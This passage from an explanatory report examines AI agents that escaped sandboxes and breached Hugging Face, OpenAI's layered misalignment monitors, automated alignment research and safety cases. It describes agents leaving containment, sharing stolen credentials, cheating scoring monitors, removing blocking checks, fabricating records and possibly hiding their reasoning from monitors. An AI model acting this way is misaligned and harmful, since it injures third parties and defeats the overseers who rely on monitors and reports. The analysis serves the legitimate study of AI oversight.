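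| 5 July | An alarm followed the crash of the package server | Staff took the server offline and closed some weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began to stop the evaluation and investigate |

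Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) rightly concludes that the monitoring was inadequate, but a better detector would not have changed the on-call staff's decision on 27 June, because they already had an alarm, had traced it to the right evaluation, and knew about the message board. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

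The company also tested how the models would have behaved with its ordinary safeguards. With ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The technical report describes similar experiments with the company's coding product as preliminary. If the result holds up, the evaluation, which had no misalignment monitor, was far more dangerous than ordinary use of the same models.

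### Pausing while the safeguards caught up

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

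Smaller runs are useful for checking whether a monitor receives the data it needs, how much it costs, and whether staff respond to its alarms, but they reveal less about misconduct that develops late in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about level, but the serious kind, such as agents passing data to one another, had risen sharply as the run went on. A short run could have ended before that rise and looked reassuring.

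The new rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyberattack abilities, they covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varied a lot between kinds of work. A company with a fixed supply of chips could then do only 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as before. Anthropic's classifiers add about 1% to computing use, but they score single answers, while OpenAI's monitors have to follow agents through long tasks.

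### The four layers

OpenAI described the system more fully on 29 October. The table follows a Spanish-language account, Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | Passes on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: a reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools | Passes on cases that still look worrying |
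| 2: investigating agents | The agent's whole history; they can also run code in a sandbox | One looks for cases that need action, another for behaviour worth studying |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network logs and other records | Decides whether to alert a person |

The layers form a cascade. OpenAI set the probes to catch as many cases as possible, so the later layers must filter out many false alarms.

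The system still raises enough false alarms to limit how OpenAI can use it. Only alarms from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Alarms from other work reach staff during office hours, and OpenAI has switched these alerts off for its internal use of its coding agent, Codex. This matters because agents also run outside office hours. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday and went on until the Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alarm within 30 minutes. Under the August rules, the staff who receive the alarm have to pause the activity themselves.

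The monitors also run separately from training. When a training example sets them off, OpenAI doesn't remove the example or change its reward, to avoid teaching the model to hide its intentions. But the model can then still earn a reward for the misconduct unless a separate grader penalises it. While the model behind the July attack was being trained, rewards of this kind reinforced its habit of probing the systems around it.

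### What the replay test showed

OpenAI ran the new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes its staff would have had time to step in.

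The starting point for these times is unclear. According to OpenAI's August timeline, agents were back on the internet on 8 July, at least two days before the breach. The 30 hours may therefore start from a later event, perhaps on the night of 9 July, when an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox got past the network controls. Agents had also reached the internet in May, during training.

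A more serious problem is that the designers already knew what the agents had done. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching these kinds of behaviour. If those improvements went into the live system, as seems likely, the replay is close to testing a detector on its own training examples. Google's team removed overlapping attacks from its probe tests to avoid this problem.

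Some invented numbers show how little such a test can add. Suppose a monitor is either good, and catches 90% of new incidents, or poor, and catches 20%, and that the two are equally likely. Its designers then tune it on a known incident until a good monitor would pass the replay 99% of the time and a poor one 95%. After a pass, the probability that the monitor is good is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

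so the test has moved it by one percentage point. If the monitor had caught a new incident instead, the probability would be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

The replay also didn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every session would have passed and given an even earlier warning. Live agents might change their methods if they learned that a monitor was running, which the recorded agents couldn't do. An early alarm also doesn't guarantee an early response, as the events of 27 June showed.

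The test was still worth doing, because if the monitors had missed an attack that their designers had studied for weeks, OpenAI would have had good reason not to trust them with anything else. OpenAI can also reuse the recording after each update to check that the monitors haven't got worse. To find out how well the monitors would handle new incidents, OpenAI could tune them on some past cases and test them on others, including break-ins at other companies that the designers had not studied.

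OpenAI also uses other tests, including simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but Diario TI notes that the company published no detection rates. It did say that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of that advantage came from the monitoring instructions, which OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

### A real escape in September

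In a real incident in September, a model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that should have been isolated. It got out through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, which OpenAI had misconfigured. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models and strengthened the containment. According to The Tribune, training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

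This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors caught a real event as it happened and a person responded, but it is only one event. At 95% confidence, one success is compatible with any detection rate above 5%, because monitors that catch 5% of such escapes would have a 5% chance of catching this one. Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that OpenAI would have learned of the escape without the monitors, when an unflagged escape might never have come to light. In both the September and July cases, a model got out onto the internet, so the September success is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch less obvious misconduct, such as a coding agent leaving a subtle fault in a program.

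The monitors raised the alarm after the model had reached the internet, so they shortened the escape but didn't prevent it. The configuration error had also gone unfixed during the weeks when OpenAI was isolating its systems and having them attacked as a test.

### What a random 5% can show

OpenAI is still studying whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

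As protection, the sample does very little. If the probes flag 90% of the sessions in which an agent misbehaves, reviewing 5% of the others raises the share that reaches the second layer to

0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 90.5%

It is much more useful for discovering a recurring blind spot. If some kind of misconduct occurs in k unflagged sessions, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one session, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred.

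The sample can also put a limit on how much the probes miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewer checks 50,000 sessions from a million that the probes passed, and finds nothing wrong. By the same reasoning that gave the minimum sample sizes for thresholds, the highest share of bad sessions, q, that fits this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes (1 − q)^50,000 equal to 5%:

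q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50,000) ≈ 3 / 50,000 = 0.00006

So even after 50,000 clean reviews, up to about 60 sessions in every million could still be bad. To lower that limit to 6 per million, the reviewer would have to check 500,000 sessions and find no bad ones.

This limit assumes the reviewer recognises every bad session it examines. If it recognises only a fraction r of them, the limit becomes 3 / (50,000 × r).

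| Share of bad sessions the reviewer recognises | Misses per million that 50,000 clean reviews still allow |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 60 |
| 80% | about 75 |
| 50% | about 120 |
| 20% | about 300 |

OpenAI could estimate r by adding sessions with known misconduct to the sample and counting how many the reviewer catches. This would measure the reviewer's performance only on the kinds of misconduct that testers thought to include. The reviewer depends partly on the agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. A model that kept its intentions out of its reasoning might evade both the reviewer and the probes, in which case the audit would find no misconduct.

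Whether 60 misses per million is acceptable depends on what one miss can lead to. On 10 July a single agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the message board for the other agents to use.

### What speed gained, and what remains untested

The quick rebuild gave OpenAI a monitor where it had none. By 18 August, about four weeks after it linked its agents to the attack, the company required monitoring for the kind of evaluation in which the incident had begun. In July, the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet, compared with 15 minutes in September. If OpenAI had waited until it could state a reliable detection rate, it would have had to pause training for much longer or let the September run go ahead without monitoring. Since the monitors mainly required computing power and staff time, switching them on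 early was clearly right.

Restarting training is different because it gives the models a permission that depends partly on the monitors. OpenAI had also isolated its systems more strictly and trained its models to stop safely when a task proves impossible. But the September escape got through the improved containment, and the monitoring caught it. To rely on the monitors this much, OpenAI needs to know how often they miss misconduct unlike July's and how they perform on a model that conceals its reasoning. It has not published either figure. A version of the system also monitors some outside customers' use of tools. There, it can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff, so good results inside the company may not carry over.

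Outside researchers have examined only an earlier version of the monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The two researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring as of 21 July and, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. A random audit of the eligible traffic can't detect what was missed in the rest.

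OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR at first repeated OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still under way. Neither group had checked the fixes or tested the expanded system.

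## Can AI systems speed up the testing?

Outside evaluators are short of people, time and good tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, that some of them got days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

Test material is scarce too. Many models now do so well on routine cybersecurity tests that their scores barely differ. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder benchmark in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to build it responsibly he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 100 flaws would cost $5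 million to $10 million.

AI systems could supply some of the missing labour, and developers already use them for parts of the work. Google, for example, used AlphaEvolve, a program that improves code by repeated trial and selection, to search for better probe designs. But AI systems can't provide the access evaluators need, which companies grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to maintain good relations with the companies, and he attributes the short deadlines and usage limits to this dependence. An automated tester would reach a usage limit sooner than a person would.

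### Agents that fix known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that gave whole research tasks to AI agents. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten, and the researchers kept one test for each kind hidden from the agents.

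| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Users who push back over several messages |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions planted in data | An agent that uses software tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
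| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under European data protection law |
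| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't change the explanation to fit them. A monitor checked the code, the small model trained for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program returned the scores. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.

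For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so an agent gained little by perfecting its score on one benchmark and neglecting another. If the shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is only 0.43. The geometric mean drops to zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

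According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The researchers used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods, then tried the chosen ones on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and in conversations run by Petri. The improvement held on the larger models and on almost all of the Petri tests.

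Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of its gap, but the resulting model closed only 2.0% of the gap on one of the other benchmarks and did worse than before on another. Agents that optimised a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. A fast search can thus produce a large gain on one benchmark that barely carries over to others. The hidden tests were also limited because they covered the same mechanism as the visible ones. They can show whether a fix for lying under pressure works on new topics, but not whether the model still lies when instructed to.

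The check on general ability was also weak. It rejected a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The ability to follow precise instructions declined for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities, but the check could rule out only large drops. The paper's current title is narrower than that of an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and fits the evidence better.

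### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which Anthropic's team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

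Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents had roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was.

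The most striking figures are for deception. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, and Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. The company sees the result as evidence for having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri's scores to guide its search, so Petri was no longer an independent test. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human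 researchers, but The Decoder reported that the results vanished in production.

### Agents given an open question

Much research has no score that an agent can try to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector of distribution shift for models that make predictions from tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and access to chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

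The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so the engineering went better than most had predicted. The original authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

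The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other ran small tests of six approaches to detecting distribution shift, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

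A reviewing agent read the drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance, and its criticism didn't fix the papers' problems. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The rejections aren't enough to show that AI can judge research better than it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Measuring the agent's judgement would have required some good papers as well.

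Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to defend. The team also discloses that some members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. The agents also had to deliver a paper and had no option to report failure.

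Opus 4.8 did the main work in both this study and Anthropic's, so the outcomes probably differed largely because of the tasks. Anthropic's agents got a score after every half-hour of training. The agents working on open questions had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

### Agents that search for failures

AI is better suited to looking for misbehaviour than to writing a paper, because a person can check a single transcript. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. Unlike a fixed test, an auditor can change a task or the task's environment, observe the model's response, and use that response to plan the next attempt.

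OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to escape a sandbox to recover lost data. Some models invented replacement records without telling the user. Researchers at Anthropic have also automated the search for categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character, which gives a developer more information than a single odd prompt would.

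OpenAI validates findings that expose a gap in its tests, then turns them into fixed tests for comparing models and trying out remedies. It can also check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained the misconduct. OpenAI doesn't say how many findings fail validation, but a large search is bound to produce some false ones. Repeating each scenario shows whether the behaviour recurs, but a grader that misreads an answer once may well misread it again, so a person also has to read the transcript.

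Even a confirmed finding doesn't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor chose the conditions that produced it. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have missed a flaw, as agents often did in the planted-flaw tests.

### Telling good research from bad

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the difficulty of evaluating research may be a fundamental barrier to automating it. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on their judgments, or at least notice its mistakes and try again. If they can't, the AI may learn to cheat the evaluation or to tell them what they want to hear.

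More ideas don't help by themselves, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of an agent's ideas are good, and reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| Ideas produced | Bad ideas accepted by reviewers | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
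| 100 | 2% | 4 | about 2 | 68% |

A developer with ten times as many ideas has ten times as many good ones, but still has to find them among the bad ones. Better reviewing raises the proportion of good ideas among those the developer keeps.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, and the safety work in this field falls into all three of his groups.

| Way of checking | Examples in safety work | Speed and quality of feedback |
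|---|---|---|
| A number goes up or down | A probe's error rate, or resistance to known jailbreaks | Fast and clear, if the number measures the right thing |
| Experiments that people must interpret | Interpretability, or studies of models with planted flaws | Slower, but new experiments can expose mistakes |
| Thought and argument alone | Threat models, or the overall logic of a safety case | Slow, and experts often continue to disagree |

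He is fairly optimistic about the experimental work, because people have a good record of judging research in fields such as biology and physics. He worries most about work that people can check only by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should learn to match.

Experiments can also be slow. An agent with 48 hours has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs. If a failure appears only after the trained model has worked for two days, the agent can't complete even one test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

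Carlsmith has several replies to the pessimists. The AI only has to match top human researchers, whose work people already manage to judge. Companies that want to automate medicine or business strategy have the same difficulty with evaluation, so they have a commercial reason to solve it. Most importantly, automated researchers could start with experiments people can check and use the results to improve the methods of checking. For instance, they could test whether people judge difficult arguments more accurately after hearing two AI systems debate them.

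*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could go wrong even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. The research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Adding agents helps little if they all make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's project, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, so the five agents were far from independent. Carlsmith's plan is still the more promising use of such agents, but it depends on people testing each new checking method on questions whose answers they already know.

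### When the tester is untrustworthy

Besides making mistakes, an AI system trying to avoid detection could sabotage a test or hold back its best work. People usually judge a colleague's research partly by what they know of her motives, and Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI would make this kind of evidence unreliable. The checks on the work itself would then have to be much stronger.

A monitor found Anthropic's agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor may have missed others, though, and Anthropic says its confidence depends on Opus 4.8 still tending to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The hidden tests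 had stronger protection that didn't depend on the agents' honesty, because they were stored under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch by sampling than ordinary error, because it can be limited to a few important results. Suppose an agent writes 100 test reports and falsifies only the one that a release depends on. A person who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. She would do better to repeat that test herself or with a system from another developer.

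Carlsmith would first respond to evidence of scheming by looking for another plan, such as slowing development. Developers might also use systems without long-term goals, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary last resort, they could give a suspect system only work they can check thoroughly, while blocking its other opportunities to do harm. He thinks this is more feasible for experiments than for conceptual work.

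Searching for failures fits that restriction well, because a developer can reproduce a reported failure without trusting the agent that found it. A report of no failures does require trust, since the agent could have found one and not reported it. The developer can plant flaws to check whether the agent reports them, but an agent that recognised the planted flaws could report only those.

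## Who decides that a tool is good enough?

AI developers usually decide alone whether a safety tool is good enough. OpenAI did so with its new monitors when it restarted training in October 2026, and it did not publish how often they miss misconduct. Some developers have begun to explain their decisions in safety cases, and OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its work.

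### Building a small safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", the scope states the conditions in which the case holds, the argument explains why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case needs more than a list of tests, because someone still has to explain why passing them makes serious harm unlikely.

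Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A classifier blocks dangerous requests, and staff review suspicious accounts. An attacker succeeds if they get detailed answers to a full set of forbidden questions. A small safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Fewer than 0.1 successful attackers a year, or one in ten years |
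| Scope | The company's chatbot, for one year, with the present model and classifier |
| Argument | Few people try, the classifier stops nearly all of them, and account reviews stop most of the rest |
| Evidence | A study of likely attackers, a red-teaming exercise and a test of the account reviews |

The study predicts ten serious attackers a year, each of whom gives up after 40 hours. Red-teamers needed 2,000 hours to find one universal jailbreak. In tests, the account reviews stopped three-quarters of the people who had a working jailbreak before they got all their answers. The expected number of successful attackers a year is then

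10 × 40 × (1 / 2,000) × 0.25 = 0.05

That is half the limit, so the company could claim to have met its objective. But a careful reviewer would question the red-teaming figure, because it depends on a single discovery. At 95% confidence, one discovery is compatible with a true rate 4.7 times as high, which would mean 0.24 successful attackers a year. To support the claim at that confidence, the company would need about 4,700 hours of red-teaming with one discovery, or 3,000 hours with none.

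The assumption most likely to fail is that attackers work alone. The calculation counts only the 400 hours that the ten attackers spend searching. If a hobbyist posts a jailbreak online, all ten can copy it. With a working jailbreak always in circulation, only the account reviews would stand in their way:

10 × 0.25 = 2.5

That is 50 times the number in the safety case. More red-teaming of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, because the measured rate of discovery could be accurate. The company would have to search for shared jailbreaks and limit how long each one keeps working. Even one week a year with a public jailbreak would add almost 0.05 successful attackers, which is nearly all the remaining margin. Anthropic has said that deploying a retrained classifier can take days, so this limit would be hard to meet.

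The scope of a safety case also includes the assumption that the classifier runs on every conversation. For almost a year, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. A safety case for those classifiers could have been sound in every other respect and still been wrong about the contractors' conversations.

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. The reviewer can work for the developer or come from outside. An outsider is more likely to question an assumption that everyone at the company shares, but may know too little about the system to notice it.

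### Objections from safety engineers

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they spread to other industries after accidents made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the general idea but too little of the method.

Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly propose writing a safety case after training, to justify a release. In established safety engineering, a team starts the safety case when it starts the design and keeps revising it until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. In the biological weapons example, a team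 that starts its safety case after training can only argue that the filter around the model is good enough, while a team that had started earlier could have asked whether to change the training so that the model learned less about dangerous biology.

They also object to missing arguments. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. The equivalent here would be to write "the classifier prevents misuse" and attach the red-teaming results. A reader couldn't tell from this that the claim assumes attackers work alone.

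A safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective.

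The objection about timing is convincing, especially since OpenAI's agents escaped during evaluations and training, before any release decision. The comparison with aviation is less helpful for judging a classifier. Aircraft engineers can use physics to predict how many parts will fail, but nobody can read a classifier's design and predict which jailbreaks will defeat it. So AI developers will have to rely on testing more than aircraft makers do, even if they start their safety cases at the right time.

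### OpenAI's approval rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains many of the parts of a safety case. It applies to models that might enable severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. Staff first list the ways a planned release could lead to such harm. They choose safeguards for each one, decide how to measure whether each safeguard works, and set a threshold it must reach. They then write a Safeguards Report with the results, the remaining risk and any notable limitations.

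The framework includes suggested claims for such a report. Against malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring catches misuse before it does too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The biological weapons example uses the first two kinds of claim, with a classifier refusing requests. Against a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or lacks the permissions to do harm.

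The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company may also ask outsiders to attack its safeguards, but only if it thinks a release warrants this and good testers are available.

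OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives no maximum miss rate and doesn't specify how confident the reviewers must be, so OpenAI sets the threshold that its own tool has to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, calls the document clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it leaves out the level of assurance. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger criticism. Even without a guarantee, a written threshold gives the Safety Advisory Group something definite to object to when a tool misses it.

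OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic's rules have moved in a similar direction. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

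There is a reasonable argument for considering competitors when judging whether a misuse filter is good enough. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's unguarded model, a strict filter prevents less harm and still blocks legitimate users. The argument is much weaker for a monitor that watches for misconduct by the model. Another company's badly monitored agents don't make OpenAI's agents less dangerous, and they add to the total risk.

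The framework has also fallen behind OpenAI's models. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level need them during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model because of its cyberattack abilities, and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by then, but it was apparently still judging them by the rules it had meant to replace.

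### A review before each new permission

By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sealed environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally it becomes available to outsiders. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

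These reviews are well timed, because each new stage gives the model new permissions. Once employees start using a model, they may give it access to the wider internet, OpenAI's code and its internal messages. Whoever approves that step is relying on the monitors and the model's training to prevent harm that the sealed environment would have contained.

OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back. This is useful evidence that its safety requirements can stop a commercially valuable product. But OpenAI's account gives no minimum detection rate for any of its tools, and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

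Separate reviews can miss problems that build up from one stage to the next. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to divide a safety case by stage of development, because early decisions affect everything that follows. For example, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been rewarded in training for probing the systems around it. A reviewer who looked only at the finished model and its sandbox would have missed this important reason to expect trouble.

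A company can also make a wrong approval less harmful by making it easier to reverse. OpenAI has built a control that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Chinese news site IT Home. This will help most when staff already know that something is wrong, and it won't help with misconduct that no monitor detects. In the September escape, some of the time passed before anyone had reviewed the alarm, so a faster stop would have shortened only the time after that review.

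### Outsiders who work inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations. Embedded assessors work inside a company and can examine records and systems that outside testers never see. The table is based on the terms that the organisations published and Mowshowitz collected.

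| Organisation | What it will examine | Length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what the monitors missed | Not stated | Not stated |
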